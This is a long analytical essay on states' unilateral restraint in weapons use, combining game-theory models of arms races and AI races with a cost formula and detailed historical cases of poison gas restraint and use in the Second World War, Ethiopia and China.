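# Unilateral restraint in weapons use and adoption, and its strategic costs

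## What unilateral restraint is and how its cost can be counted

Unilateral restraint is a state's decision not to use, own or develop a weapon although its main rivals have made no binding promise to do the same. States have practised it with poison gas, biological weapons, nuclear tests and anti-satellite missiles, for periods ranging from a few months to decades. Critics object that a rival can exploit it. Defenders answer that states mostly renounce weapons they had little use for, or weapons whose use would have brought retaliation. Either side may be right about a given weapon, so it is more useful to ask what a particular state lost by a particular decision.

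Arms-control specialists usually speak of "unilateral initiatives". Bidgood and Revill (2026), in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, define these as steps by one state or a group of states to cut or eliminate arsenals without necessarily demanding anything in return. In the wider sense, restraint also includes keeping a full arsenal but never using it. Bidgood and Revill say unilateral initiatives are fast and flexible because nobody has to negotiate them. But the rival may not follow, the two sides usually have no agreed way to verify the steps, and a government can reverse them on its own.

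### What a state gives up, and on what terms

Declining to use a weapon is the lightest form of unilateral restraint. During the Second World War, the European powers held large stocks of gas but did not use them against each other's armies. Such a state can reverse its decision quickly, and its stocks still deter the enemy in the meantime. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, Schelling (2005) thought that the unwritten understandings between Washington and Moscow mostly concerned what the two did with their weapons, and much less what they possessed.

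Declining to own a weapon goes further than declining to use it. South Africa ended its nuclear programme in the late 1980s and became the first country to eliminate all its nuclear capabilities unilaterally, according to *How to control?*, an EU course text on arms control. A state that has scrapped its weapons depends on its readiness, meaning any remaining stocks, factories, training and research that would let it end its restraint quickly.

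The strategic loss from restraint is hardest to estimate when a state declines to develop a weapon, because nobody yet knows what the weapon can do. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) recounts how American officials argued over a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. Opponents believed that the United States had enough margin to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought that such a lead made catastrophe all but certain. Much of that disagreement concerned how long a follower needs to catch up with a leader and what can happen to the follower before then.

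Real pledges often fall between these categories. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) lists production and access to the underlying technology as other things that can be limited. The American pledge of 2022 on anti-satellite weapons covers only destructive tests of missiles launched from the earth directly at a satellite. It left the United States free to own such missiles and to fire them in a war. The pledge is a clear example of unilateral restraint because the United States attached no conditions to it and kept it in place after Russia and China responded negatively.

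Conditional restraint lasts only as long as the rival holds back too. In February 2019, the day after the United States announced its withdrawal from the treaty banning ground-launched missiles of intermediate range, Russia declared that it would not deploy such missiles in any region until American ones appeared there. Washington and its allies held that Russia had already broken the treaty. Russia ended this moratorium in August 2025. Conditional restraint doesn't require a signed agreement. Schelling saw the same mechanism in the unwritten halt to nuclear tests of his own day, which rested on the expectation that "each will abstain only if the other does". But each side must be able to see what the other is doing. If a rival secretly continues a programme it claims to have stopped, the other state is restrained alone without knowing it.

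Some treaties are a mixed case because militarily important states have not joined them. One example is the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, which are set off by a person rather than a vehicle. The restraint is mutual if a member's likely enemy has also joined. Otherwise it amounts to unilateral restraint, and the member must formally withdraw from the treaty if it wants to stop.

### Three games between rivals

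Game theory reduces a rivalry like this to two states that each choose either to keep the weapon or to exercise restraint. The analysis depends on how each state ranks the four possible outcomes. In the table, 4 is the state's best outcome and 1 is its worst, and the rival ranks the outcomes the same way from its own side.

| Game | Both restrain | State restrains, rival keeps | State keeps, rival restrains | Both keep |
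|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Assurance game | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Harmony | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by keeping the weapon whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival restrains itself, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival does not. Both states therefore keep the weapon and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had given it up. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of strategic scenarios for testing AI models, frames limits on autonomous weapons this way. In its scenario, a defence minister's laboratories already fly drones that can kill without human confirmation. If both sides enforce a limit, they keep rough parity. The minister's preferred outcome is to speed ahead while the rival honours the limit, which would give the minister's side a decisive edge in the air.

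The assurance game differs only in ranking mutual restraint above being the only armed side. Each side's best reply is to copy the other, so both restraining and both arming are stable outcomes. The game is also called the stag hunt, after Rousseau's hunters, who catch the stag only if none of them runs off after a rabbit. Jervis applies the same ranking to arms, from mutual disarmament at the top down to being disarmed while others are armed. A state in this game keeps the weapon because it doubts the other will restrain itself, not because it wants to exploit the other.

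In the last game, restraint is best whatever the rival does. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, calls this Harmony and gives the example of a country that believes in free trade and opens its ports even to countries that keep their tariffs. Schelling describes something close to a military equivalent. He wrote that building a nuclear force that can survive an attack and respond slowly, without having to fire at the first warning, "may not be a bad policy to follow unilaterally", though it is more valuable if the enemy does the same.

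The cost of restraining alone is the value of "both keep" in the table minus the value of "state restrains, rival keeps". That difference is positive in the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game, and negative in Harmony. Jervis thought that fear of restraining alone was the main cause of rivalry between states that would both settle for peace. If a state can tolerate restraining alone, it can wait to see what its rival does and arm afterwards.

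The word "unilateral" doesn't show which of these games a state is in, because it describes how a government decided and not how it ranks the outcomes. Bidgood and Revill study two episodes that show this. In July 1985 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced a halt to nuclear tests from 6 August to 1 January, to be extended if the United States also stopped. The United States was developing a new generation of nuclear weapons and did not stop. Some in Washington also thought that the Soviet Union had just completed its own round of tests, in which case it had given up very little by halting. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced unilateral cuts, mainly in short-range nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev answered with cuts of his own within seven days. By then both countries had finished modernising their strategic forces, and Bush worried most about what would happen to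 Soviet warheads as the Soviet Union broke up.

In 1991, withdrawing those weapons was probably worthwhile for Washington whatever Moscow did, which is close to Harmony. In 1985, the American government apparently preferred to test regardless of what Moscow did. That fits a prisoner's dilemma, but it also fits what Oye calls Deadlock, where at least one side prefers a mutual arms race to mutual restraint and there is nothing to bargain over. Oye repeats the political scientist Harrison Wagner's advice to suspect Harmony when parties cooperate, before admiring how they overcame temptation. For weapons, this means checking whether a state wanted the weapon at all before crediting it with a sacrifice.

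Governments can also misjudge the game they are in. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memorandum on railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. It favoured a British line after comparing Britain building alone, Russia building alone and both building, but it left out the case in which neither built. More subtly, governments can misread a rival's preferences. Plous (1985), in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, tested the prisoner's dilemma as a model of the nuclear arms race against survey data from the United States Senate and from stand-ins for the Soviet elite. Plous (1993), in *The Nuclear Arms Race*, argued that by then a "Perceptual Dilemma" fitted better. In this dilemma, each side likes mutual reductions best and fears disarming alone most, but believes that the other would most like to be the only one armed. In the table's terms, each state has the preferences of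 an assurance game but believes the other has those of a prisoner's dilemma.

The distinction affects whether disarming first can work. *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (Plous, 1987) reports an experiment in which a strategy of disarmament initiatives drew significantly more cooperation from subjects in a Perceptual Dilemma than from subjects in a prisoner's dilemma. Laboratory subjects do not risk the destruction of their cities, and evidence about Soviet preferences drawn from stand-ins is weak. The finding is better evidence that the success of such initiatives depends on the game than it is of which game the Cold War was.

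In recent models of AI races, the modeller's choice of payoffs can settle much of the answer in advance. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) scores a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so a country that pauses alone must lose, and the race is a prisoner's dilemma. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) starts from the dangers of the race itself and models it as an assurance game. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), the same pause can lead to either of these games or to Harmony, depending largely on how a government weighs the harm from losing control of AI against the prize for winning.

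The payoffs in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) show how Deadlock can become a dilemma. In a single round, a player earns 2.4 for being unsafe alone, 2 if both are unsafe, 1 if both are safe and 0.6 for being safe alone. This is Deadlock, because both players do better when both are unsafe than when both are safe. Over the whole race, however, unsafe play builds up a risk of losing everything. Two players who are always safe expect 59 each, and two who are always unsafe expect 68 each multiplied by the chance of escaping ruin. The game becomes a dilemma once the risk of ruin passes about 13 per cent, because mutual safety is then worth more than mutual unsafe play.

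### A rough account of the cost

Rankings give the sign of the cost and leave its size open. The following sum is simple bookkeeping for comparing cases, not a model from the literature:

C = p[(Vw − Vs) − R] + H − G

C is the cost of restraint to the state when its rival keeps the weapon. The probability of a war in which the weapon would matter is p. Vw is what the weapon would achieve in that war, and Vs is what the best substitute would achieve, whether that is another permitted weapon, a tactic or an ally. Vw − Vs is therefore the weapon's added military value. R is the harm the state avoids by not using the weapon, namely retaliation in kind (with the same type of weapon) and any wider escalation. H is what the state spends on substitutes and readiness, whether or not war occurs. G is the political gain from restraint, such as goodwill among allies or support at home.

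Suppose, with invented numbers, that p is 0.05, Vw is 100, Vs is 80, R is 10, H is 1 and G is 0.5. The added military value is 20. Subtracting the avoided retaliation leaves 10, and multiplying by the one-in-twenty chance of war gives 0.5. Adding 1 for spending and subtracting 0.5 for political gain gives a cost of 1.0. If the enemy can retaliate much harder, so that R is 40, the bracket becomes −20 and the war term becomes −1. The total cost is then −0.5, which means restraint brings a net benefit.

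The break-even point in this example is an R of 30. If the enemy cannot respond at all and nothing else escalates, R is 0 and the cost rises to 1.5. Better substitutes lower the cost. With R back at 10, raising Vs from 80 to 95 reduces it to 0.25, provided the improvement is free. Schelling similarly suggested that one way to strengthen the unwritten rule against using nuclear weapons in a limited war was to become better at fighting without them.

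The costs and benefits of restraint depend on which decision the state has made. A state that declines to use its gas spends little on readiness, because the gas is still in the depot. One that has destroyed its stock must pay to keep the ability to rearm, and that spending can reduce the political gain. *Arms Control and Strategic Nuclear Weapons*, a report by the US Congressional Research Service, pointed out that unilateral cuts gave the United States the flexibility to restore its forces quickly, and that Russia might feel threatened by this flexibility. Bidgood and Revill accordingly advise states that want a rival to reciprocate to choose steps that are costly and hard to reverse. Such steps make a state's restraint more credible but reduce its readiness.

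The sum has a serious gap because it holds p fixed, whereas giving up a weapon may itself make war more or less likely. If a war would mean a loss of 500 for the state on the same scale, and restraint raised the chance of war from 5 to 6 per cent, the extra expected loss would be 5, which is far larger than any other entry in the example. If restraint calmed the rival and lowered the chance by one point, the gain would be just as large. The sum also combines lives, territory and money in V and R using a common unit, and any exchange rate between them is a political judgement.

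### Why the cost is hard to observe

Most of C comes from a war that usually does not happen. Suppose twenty states are in the position of the first example, with R at 10. On average, nineteen of them never fight the war, and each has a net expense of 0.5. One fights it and is worse off by 10.5. The average is 1.0, as the formula says, but an observer who looks at any of the nineteen sees a weapon that nobody needed and a restraint that cost almost nothing. If R is 40 instead, the nineteen look the same, and only the outcome for the state that went to war shows that restraint was worth having. With ten states instead of twenty, there is a 60 per cent chance that none of them fights the war, in which case nobody could tell from the record whether R was 10 or 40.

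Even when a war does happen, a historian can see only how a campaign went without the weapon and has to estimate how it would have gone with it. A defeated army may blame the missing weapon for a battle it would have lost anyway, while a victorious army may never ask how many lives the weapon would have saved.

*Deterrence and the Arms Race* warns that when two nuclear powers approach a confrontation and one stops short, it is much harder than it seems to infer that fear of retaliation stopped it. The state may have had other reasons to stop, or may never have meant to go further. R is therefore as hard to observe as the added military value it offsets.

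Governments announce pledges for financial and technical reasons as well as strategic ones, and outsiders often cannot tell which, so it may be doubtful that a pledge involved any restraint. For example, Dmitry Stefanovich, a contributor to Bidgood and Revill's study, finds that Russia deployed no missiles covered by its moratorium on any meaningful scale between 2019 and mid-2025, and he credits the moratorium with slowing the arms race in Europe somewhat. He concedes that Russia may instead have lacked the industrial capacity to build the missiles. In December 2025, four months after the moratorium ended, Russia put its Oreshnik intermediate-range missile on duty in Belarus. It had some capacity by then, but may not have had it in 2020. If Russia could not build the missiles then, the moratorium cost it almost nothing.

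The best evidence comes from wars in which a state had stockpiled a weapon and had reason to use it, but did not. Staff papers can show what commanders expected the weapon to achieve and what retaliation they feared. These are also estimates, but the people who made them had their own armies at stake.

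## Fear of retaliation: gas in Europe, 1939–1945

The Second World War in Europe comes close to providing that kind of evidence. British and German leaders discussed using gas first, yet with minor exceptions neither side used it on a European battlefield. The usual explanation is fear of retaliation in kind. Since the war was already under way, p in the sum above was effectively 1, and the strategic cost of restraint depended mainly on whether the added military value of gas outweighed that retaliation.

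### A promise not to strike first

Gas caused more than a million casualties in the First World War, over 100,000 of them fatal. The Geneva Protocol, signed in June 1925 and in force since 1928, bans the use of poison gas and bacteriological weapons in war. It contains no means of verification and leaves states free to develop, make and stockpile both kinds of weapon.

Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, points out that the parties agreed to be bound "as between themselves". This wording makes the Protocol a contract. If one party uses gas against another, the victim may respond with gas, and a party has no obligation under the Protocol to an enemy that never joined. Many governments stated this explicitly when they ratified. France, Britain and the Soviet Union all declared that the Protocol bound them only towards other parties, and would cease to bind them towards any enemy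 that broke it or whose allies broke it (Nuclear Threat Initiative, *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*). Germany ratified in 1929 without a reservation, but on Zanders's reading the contract gave it the same right to respond with gas.

For many parties, then, the Protocol amounted to a promise not to use the banned weapons first. The later treaties on biological and chemical weapons instead commit each member "never under any circumstances" to use the weapon, so one state's violation does not release the others.

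The United States did not ratify the Protocol until 1975, because the Army's Chemical Warfare Service and the chemical industry lobbied against it in the 1920s and the Senate did not vote on it then. American restraint during the war therefore rested on the president's policy, not a treaty.

### British plans, warnings and second thoughts

Britain had ratified the Geneva Protocol, but its commanders doubted early on that its promise not to use gas first would survive a crisis. At a joint meeting in April 1940, army and air staffs noted that government policy allowed gas only in retaliation, and warned of a possible "change of heart" if the war became really grim. On 15 June, with France collapsing, General Sir John Dill, the head of the British Army, proposed gassing a German landing even if the Germans had not used gas themselves. The Glasgow newspaper The Herald used files in the Public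 Record Office to reconstruct the argument that followed. Dill thought that troops crowded on a beach would make "a splendid target" and that a country fighting for its existence should use whatever offered the best chance of success.

Dill's own colleagues objected. The Director of Home Defence replied that Britain would throw away the moral advantage of keeping its pledges in return for a minor tactical surprise, and that German retaliation would be very serious "in this overcrowded little island". Major General Henderson, Dill's chief of staff, wrote that some people would begin to wonder whether it mattered which side won.

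Winston Churchill, prime minister since May, sided with Dill. He wrote on 30 June that Britain had no need to wait for the enemy to use gas, because the Germans would certainly use it if they thought it would help them. The Royal Air Force assembled twelve squadrons for gas attacks. The Chiefs of Staff Committee's *Plans for Employment of Gas from the Air in Retaliation* (1940) records that in October the chiefs also asked the Air Ministry for plans for "instant retaliation" if Germany used gas first. The same gas stocks could supply either a British first strike or retaliation.

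Kleber and Birdsell (1966), in *The Chemical Warfare Service*, the US Army's official history, hold that Britain had to limit itself to retaliation because its gas stocks were small and Germany dominated the air. That doesn't quite fit the papers of 1940, which show that the prime minister and the head of the army were prepared to break the Protocol when Britain was most exposed to German bombers. Germany never landed, so nobody can know whether they would have used gas. Still, the episode suggests that fear of retaliation may not restrain a government that expects to be conquered anyway.

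By 1942 Britain was strong enough in the air to threaten retaliation on behalf of an ally. The Soviet government had told London that the Germans might use gas on the Eastern Front. In a broadcast on 10 May, Churchill announced that Britain would treat an unprovoked gas attack on Russia as an attack on itself, and would use its air superiority to carry gas warfare into Germany "on the largest possible scale". Versions of the text differ on the targets. Von Hippel (2022) prints "military objectives in Germany", while an Allied staff paper quoted in Moon's *Pressing at the Limits* has "the towns and cities of Germany". Berlin replied that Churchill was inventing a German gas plan to hide his own, and promised the British people "a fearful revenge".

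President Roosevelt gave a similar warning to Japan in June 1942. A year later he pledged that the United States would never use gas first and would answer any gas attack on its allies in kind.

These threats exceeded the capacity to carry them out. Kleber and Birdsell judge that the swift retaliation Roosevelt promised in 1942 would have been impossible at the time. After the autumn of 1943 the Americans held enough gas in Europe for fourteen days of air attacks, and Moon finds that their preparations still fell short of requirements in the summer of 1944. Britain was better able to carry out its threats. By 1944, according to The Herald, the Royal Air Force had over 700,000 gas bombs and spray tanks and the army had almost 4.5 million gas shells and mines.

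Churchill proposed cutting the workforce that made gas weapons. In 1944 the Inter-Services Committee on Chemical Warfare advised against any reduction until after the assault on Normandy, and he agreed to reconsider the matter thirty days after the landing. On the thirtieth day, 6 July 1944, he asked his staff to study whether Britain should start using gas.

German flying bombs were hitting London, and Churchill feared that the armies in Normandy would remain confined to a small area. He told General Hastings Ismay, his closest military adviser, that he would use gas only if it was "life or death" or would shorten the war by a year. He wanted the question studied "in cold blood", and dismissed moral objections as a matter of fashion, since everyone had used gas in the previous war. He thought Britain could probably deliver twenty tons of gas for each German ton. He argued that the Germans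 had not gassed the Normandy beaches because they feared retaliation, and took this as a sign that using gas would favour Britain.

That last step does not follow, because a gas war could have left both sides worse off. The staff's answer implied that it would at least not have helped Britain. They listed about sixty German cities as possible targets, but advised that starting chemical and biological warfare would not decisively affect the result or length of the war. The Herald reports that the military also expected gas to hinder the Allied advance and bring worldwide condemnation. Julian Lewis' *Churchill and Gas Warfare* (2013) stresses that the report rejected first use on military grounds alone. On 29 July Churchill gave way, complaining that he could not prevail against "the parsons and the warriors at the same time", and asked to reopen the matter if things got worse.

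The July plan would have been a first use of gas and a breach of the Protocol, although some accounts describe it as retaliation for German rockets.

### Why Germany held back

Germany initially refrained from using gas because it was a low priority. *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?* (Legro, 2000) finds that Germany's army and chemists had no qualms about gas, but that many of the newest agents were not in usable form when the war began. Early victories with tanks and aircraft then made gas seem unnecessary, and raw materials grew scarce. Legro concludes that these factors lowered Germany's priority for gas even apart from the fear of retaliation. Kleber and Birdsell add that gas would have slowed the German advance in those years.

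Germany nonetheless had nerve agents, which its enemies lacked and which were far more poisonous than the gases of the First World War. Its chemists had discovered them in the 1930s while looking for insecticides, and a factory was producing one of them, tabun, by 1942. British and American intelligence knew nothing of these agents until the Allies captured munitions at the end of the war.

In May 1943, Hitler discussed using gas against the Soviet army with Albert Speer, his armaments minister, and Otto Ambros, a chemist from the company I. G. Farben. According to von Hippel, Ambros warned that the Allies could make more gas than Germany. Hitler conceded this for the older gases but said that Germany had a monopoly on tabun. Ambros replied, wrongly, that the Allies knew about tabun too and could outproduce Germany in it. He may have inferred this from American scientific journals, which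 had stopped publishing work on related chemicals. The American censors were protecting research on the insecticide DDT, which the Germans already knew about.

Even without this mistake, German officers had good reason to fear a gas war. By 1944 the Allies controlled the air over Germany, and Germany had no large stock of protective clothing. Kleber and Birdsell judged that its gas stockpile had become adequate for defensive use, but the transport needed to move it was close to collapse. Germany could have put gas in the missiles it was firing at England, but its military experts concluded that this would add little to the damage and terror the missiles already caused.

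The fullest account of the final months comes from Speer's testimony of 21 June 1946, in the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Transcript for IMT* (1946). Speer named the propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels, the labour leader Robert Ley and Hitler's secretary Martin Bormann as the political leaders who wanted to use the nerve agents. He said that no military man favoured it, since Allied air superiority meant that unprotected German cities would suffer a catastrophe "in no time at all". Hitler insisted that production continue, but Speer claimed that he had stopped it by cutting off supplies in November 1944. He was on trial for his life and had strong reason to present himself as having prevented a gas war. His report of the generals' reasoning is easier to believe, because it did little for his defence and fits other sources on German exposure to bombing.

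### The ship at Bari

On the evening of 2 December 1943, German aircraft bombed Bari, a crowded port in southern Italy that supplied the British Eighth Army and an American air force. The American freighter *John Harvey* was waiting there to unload 2,000 mustard gas bombs. The Military Health System's *Mustard Disaster at Bari* (2015) explains that the United States had sent the gas to Italy as a reserve, to back Roosevelt's promise to retaliate. Burning debris set the ship alight and it exploded, killing everyone on board. Mustard mixed with the oil on the water, where survivors from other ships were swimming.

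Few people ashore knew about the cargo, so hospital staff wrapped the men in blankets without removing their soaked clothes. Doctors began to suspect a chemical agent only when patients started dying. The U.S. Navy's *Naval Armed Guard at Bari, Italy* (1946) gives 628 gas casualties among the men in hospital, 69 of whom died. Von Hippel gives at least 617 casualties and 83 deaths among servicemen and merchant seamen, but nobody counted the civilians who breathed the smoke.

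The Allies tried to keep the cause secret, and Churchill was especially insistent because he feared a German propaganda victory. After the news leaked, the British and American chiefs of staff said they would not use gas unless the enemy did first, but were "fully prepared to retaliate".

A state that relies on retaliation wants its enemy to know that it has gas, but may not want the enemy to know where. The historian Richard Overy, reviewing Marion Girard Dorsey's history of Allied gas policy in EuropeNow (*Holding Their Breath*, 2024), describes the worry that an enemy who discovered gas stocks near the front might expect a gas attack and strike first. At Bari, this secrecy left the *John Harvey* without priority for unloading, so the ship was still in the harbour four days after arriving, and it delayed treatment for the victims.

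Kleber and Birdsell think the Allies moved gas into Italy too soon because they feared a German gas attack on the landings there. By early 1944 the American forces had enough gas to lay bands of it across most of the Italian peninsula. Germany kept its stocks further back. Allied troops found small stores in Sicily, but their placement suggested the Germans had no plan to use them. Intelligence reports before the invasion of France placed German gas there, but the invading troops found none until they reached Germany. Von Hippel puts the German air force's stock at half a million gas bombs, so both sides had the means for a large gas war, even if only the Allies had moved theirs up to the front.

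### How well deterrence explains the outcome

*Chemical weapons and deterrence* (Moon, 1984) treats the war as a case study in deterrence, and much of the evidence fits that reading. Retaliation comes up in the British argument of 1940, in Churchill's explanation of German behaviour and in Speer's account of the generals. Italy and Japan did use gas in this period, but against Ethiopians and Chinese who could not retaliate with gas.

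The German government murdered Jews with gas on an enormous scale. Julian Lewis infers that it used gas on them and not on enemy armies because only the armies could retaliate. The comparison has limits, since killing prisoners differs from using gas in battle, and the German leadership would have murdered its captives with or without gas. But the murders make it hard to believe that those leaders had any moral objection to gas itself.

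Moon describes how the Hebrew Committee of National Liberation, a small group in Washington, asked the American joint chiefs of staff in September 1944 to threaten Germany with gas unless it stopped gassing Jews. The chiefs' strategic advisers predicted that the Germans would continue the killing and that the Allies would then have to start a gas war, with heavy losses of their own. The chiefs declined, saying the matter was outside their authority. Even late in the war, the prospect of a gas war deterred the Allies too, and their promise of retaliation protected only members of the military coalition.

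The threat of retaliation still held in 1945, even though Germany had nearly lost, its cities were in ruins, and a government with little left to protect should be hard to deter. This was partly because the people who could obstruct a gas attack still had something to lose. Speer said his decisive reason for opposing gas was to avoid crimes that others would hold against the German people after defeat. Whatever his real motive in 1944, officials and officers who expected to outlive the regime had to think about what the victors would do to them and to the country. The three men he named as advocates of gas had tied themselves much more closely to Hitler.

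Gas was also becoming less useful to Germany. American officials quoted in *Poison Gas Boomerang for Germans*, a September 1944 report in New Zealand's Manawatu Times, thought that Germany had missed its best opportunity to use gas during the invasion and could now cause only limited trouble with it, while Allied gas might end the war. The damage that Germany could still suffer was falling, but the added value of gas was probably falling faster. Given the state of its railways, Germany might have found little use for gas even without fear of retaliation, so the last months of the war are weak evidence for deterrence.

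The Normandy landings of June 1944 are a better test, because the Allied troops on the beaches were a concentrated target in a battle that could decide the war in the west. Churchill called them the greatest temptation the Germans had ever faced. General Omar Bradley, who commanded the American ground forces, believed that even a light use of gas on Omaha Beach would have been decisive. Germany did not use it. Fear of retaliation is the most natural explanation, but the absence of German gas in France complicates it. If no stocks were within reach, Germany's commanders had no real choice that morning, and its restraint resulted from earlier decisions about production and storage. Fear influenced those decisions, as did shortage and neglect.

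Another difficulty, which Overy raises, is that fear of retaliation did not stop either side from bombing cities, although each knew that the other would bomb back. He takes this as a sign that people dreaded gas more than other weapons, for reasons that remain unclear. Bombing's greater military value may also explain much of the difference. For several years Britain had almost no way of striking Germany except from the air, so giving up bombing would have been a serious military loss. Giving up gas still left it with high explosive and incendiaries, which served most of the same purposes. A fairly modest fear of retaliation is enough to stop a state from using a weapon that it can easily replace. Any use of gas was also a clear violation, whereas the limits on bombing eroded one raid at a time. The main rival explanations, a moral taboo and the habits of military culture, could have strengthened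 the restraint on gas without being its main cause.

Germany thought the Allies had more gas, and deadlier kinds, than they did. This made first use look more dangerous than it was and helped to restrain Germany. Churchill and his staff didn't know about Germany's nerve agents, so first use looked safer to them than it was. Churchill's ratio of twenty tons to one compared only weight and didn't allow for how much more poisonous the German gas might be. Had the staff accepted his argument in July 1944, Britain might have started a gas war against an enemy with better gas and half a million bombs to put it in.

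### What each side gave up

Britain judged that it gave up very little by not using gas. Churchill was willing to use it only if Britain was fighting for survival or if gas would shorten the war by a year. The staff found that it would not decisively affect the war's length. Kleber and Birdsell reach a similar view of the Americans, who lacked the means for a gas war early on and later saw no need for one because they were winning without it.

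Germany's case is less certain. On the Eastern Front in 1943, a surprise attack with nerve agents might have brought a significant local success. The possible gain in Normandy was larger, if Bradley was right and if Germany could have brought gas to the beaches despite Allied air superiority. But the Allies could have kept gassing German cities until the war ended, eleven months later. Germany would have gained overall only if gas had defeated the invasion and that defeat had spared Germany more harm than the gas attacks on its cities caused. This is possible but seems unlikely. Restraint probably left Germany no worse off on balance and may have saved a great many German lives. This estimate is very uncertain because nobody had any experience of using nerve agents in war.

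Maintaining readiness was the more certain burden. About 5,300 people worked on Britain's gas stocks, and another 500 made containers and spray tanks. The deaths at Bari were also part of this burden. Kleber and Birdsell note that the Allies could have abandoned much of this effort had they known their enemies' intentions. They still consider the American share worthwhile, because Germany might have been tempted to use gas in Normandy against a less prepared enemy.

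This makes the case a poor example of unilateral restraint. Roosevelt's 1943 pledge is the closest to one, since no treaty obliged him to make it, but he coupled it with a threat of retaliation. The others were bound by a treaty promise that left them the right to retaliate, and they had large stocks of gas to do it with. Those stocks removed the temptation that drives the prisoner's dilemma, which here would be to gain an advantage by being the only one using gas. A state can hardly do that when its rival can answer within days or weeks, so it has to choose between both sides using gas and neither using it. Restraint therefore did not require either government to trust the other.

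Each side did have to be able to recognise a violation. Dorsey, in Overy's summary, argues that the Allies could retaliate only if they had solid knowledge that the enemy was using gas as approved policy. At Bari, Allied sailors were dying of mustard gas after a German air raid, and most of the people treating them did not know that the gas came from an American cargo. If commanders had not known this either, they could have concluded that Germany had used gas.

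## What gas would have added where the enemy could not answer

Fear of retaliation cannot explain restraint towards an enemy that has no gas. In the sum used earlier, R is then close to zero, so the wartime cost of restraint is roughly the added military value of gas minus any political gain from holding back. Italy and Japan faced such enemies in the 1930s, and both used gas. The United States was in nearly the same position in the Pacific but did not use gas. Iraq used gas through most of the 1980s against Iran, which at first had none.

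### Ethiopia and China

Italy invaded Ethiopia on 3 October 1935 with about 110,000 soldiers, supported by tanks and 300 aircraft. Some 800,000 Ethiopians faced them, most armed with spears and other traditional weapons. Both countries were parties to the Geneva Protocol, though Ethiopia had joined only thirteen days earlier. *Proteste inascoltate* (Carnevale, 2023) describes how Italian forces prepared stocks of gas in Eritrea and Somalia, and how Mussolini took personal responsibility for the decision.

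The Italians seem to have held gas in reserve until their advance ran into trouble. Grip and Hart (2009), in *The use of chemical weapons in the 1935–36 Italo-Ethiopian War*, find no reliable report of gas before December 1935, when an Ethiopian counter-offensive blunted the invasion and cut some Italian supply lines. Italian aircraft then dropped mustard gas on soldiers who wore light clothing and were often barefoot. The gas protected the flanks of the Italian columns, disrupted Ethiopian movements and broke morale. Grip and Hart conclude that it played an important part in turning the fighting in Italy's favour. They cite a Soviet estimate that gas caused 15,000 of 50,000 Ethiopian casualties, but doubt that anyone will ever establish accurate numbers.

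Gas clearly helped Italy, but Italy would probably still have won without it, though later than May 1936 and with heavier losses. Italy controlled the air, and HistoryNet, a history magazine's website, describes how tanks, ground-attack aircraft and supply by air drove the campaign. Restraint would have gained Italy little politically, because Britain and France saw it as a possible ally against Germany, and the League of Nations did not intervene when Ethiopia protested about the gas.

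Japan used gas in China for much longer. *Research Notes on Japanese Poison Gas Warfare in China* (Wakabayashi, 1992) summarises a history by Chi Hsüeh-jen that a research division of the Chinese army had published the year before. Historians had until then relied on a 1946 Chinese count of 1,312 uses of gas and 36,968 casualties. Chi raised the totals to 2,091 uses and about 80,000 casualties between 1937 and 1945. His book appeared while China was pressing Japan to remove some two million abandoned gas shells and canisters, so he had a political reason to find high numbers. But Awaya Kentarō, the leading Japanese authority on the subject, found that the account agreed with Japanese army documents on many points.

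By Chi's figures, an attack on regular Chinese troops caused 28 casualties on average, while an attack on communist guerrillas caused 78, many of them civilians. About 6,000 of the 47,000 casualties in attacks on regular troops died, but this understates the role of gas in the killing, because Japanese soldiers often disabled their opponents with milder gases and then killed them with bayonets or bullets. The Chinese had so little equipment that they made masks by wrapping charcoal in cloth. Gas therefore spared Japanese infantry much hard fighting in small actions, but after eight years and some two thousand gas attacks, Japan had still not defeated China.

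Japanese orders on gas also varied with the enemy. *Legacies of Japan's Biochemical Warfare*, a book extract on the blog Far Outliers (2005), recounts that in July 1940 Emperor Hirohito let the army's commander in southern China use gas. A year later, when troops moved into southern French Indochina, the chief of staff explicitly forbade it. The extract presumes that Tokyo did not want to use gas on Western nations that could retaliate. The French did not resist the move, so Japan gave up very little by forbidding gas, but the ban fits a wider pattern of using it on enemies that could not retaliate. Doglia (2018) finds that Japan used the output of its largest gas factory almost exclusively against China.

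### American proposals to gas Japanese garrisons

The 1938 American war plan against Japan allowed the use of gas from the first day, according to *Re-examining the History of Chemical Warfare*, a series of essays on a specialist blog. Roosevelt's 1943 pledge ruled that out, but heavy casualties soon led some officers to question the pledge. In November 1943 the United States suffered more than 3,400 casualties in four days while capturing Tarawa atoll. *Why We Didn't Use Poison Gas in World War II*, by the historian Barton Bernstein (American Heritage, 1985), reports that Major General William Porter, the head of the Chemical Warfare Service, then urged the army to start using gas. Porter argued that American air superiority removed any danger of Japanese reprisals.

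Japan could not retaliate effectively, but the army turned Porter down, mainly because Japan's ally Germany might have responded with gas against the coming landings in France. Moon's *United States Chemical Warfare Policy in World War II* stresses that the Allied coalition controlled American policy. Until Germany surrendered, R was therefore well above zero for the United States even on a Pacific island.

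The Americans invaded Iwo Jima in February 1945 and suffered about 26,000 casualties, including nearly 7,000 dead. Almost all of the roughly 20,000 Japanese defenders died. General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, then proposed using gas on Okinawa before the landing there. He later said it would have kept the Japanese in gas masks for about a week and weakened them so much that the invasion "could have been accomplished with little loss of life". He said the British had objected, again because they feared German gas attacks in Europe. Bernstein found no record that Marshall raised the idea with Roosevelt.

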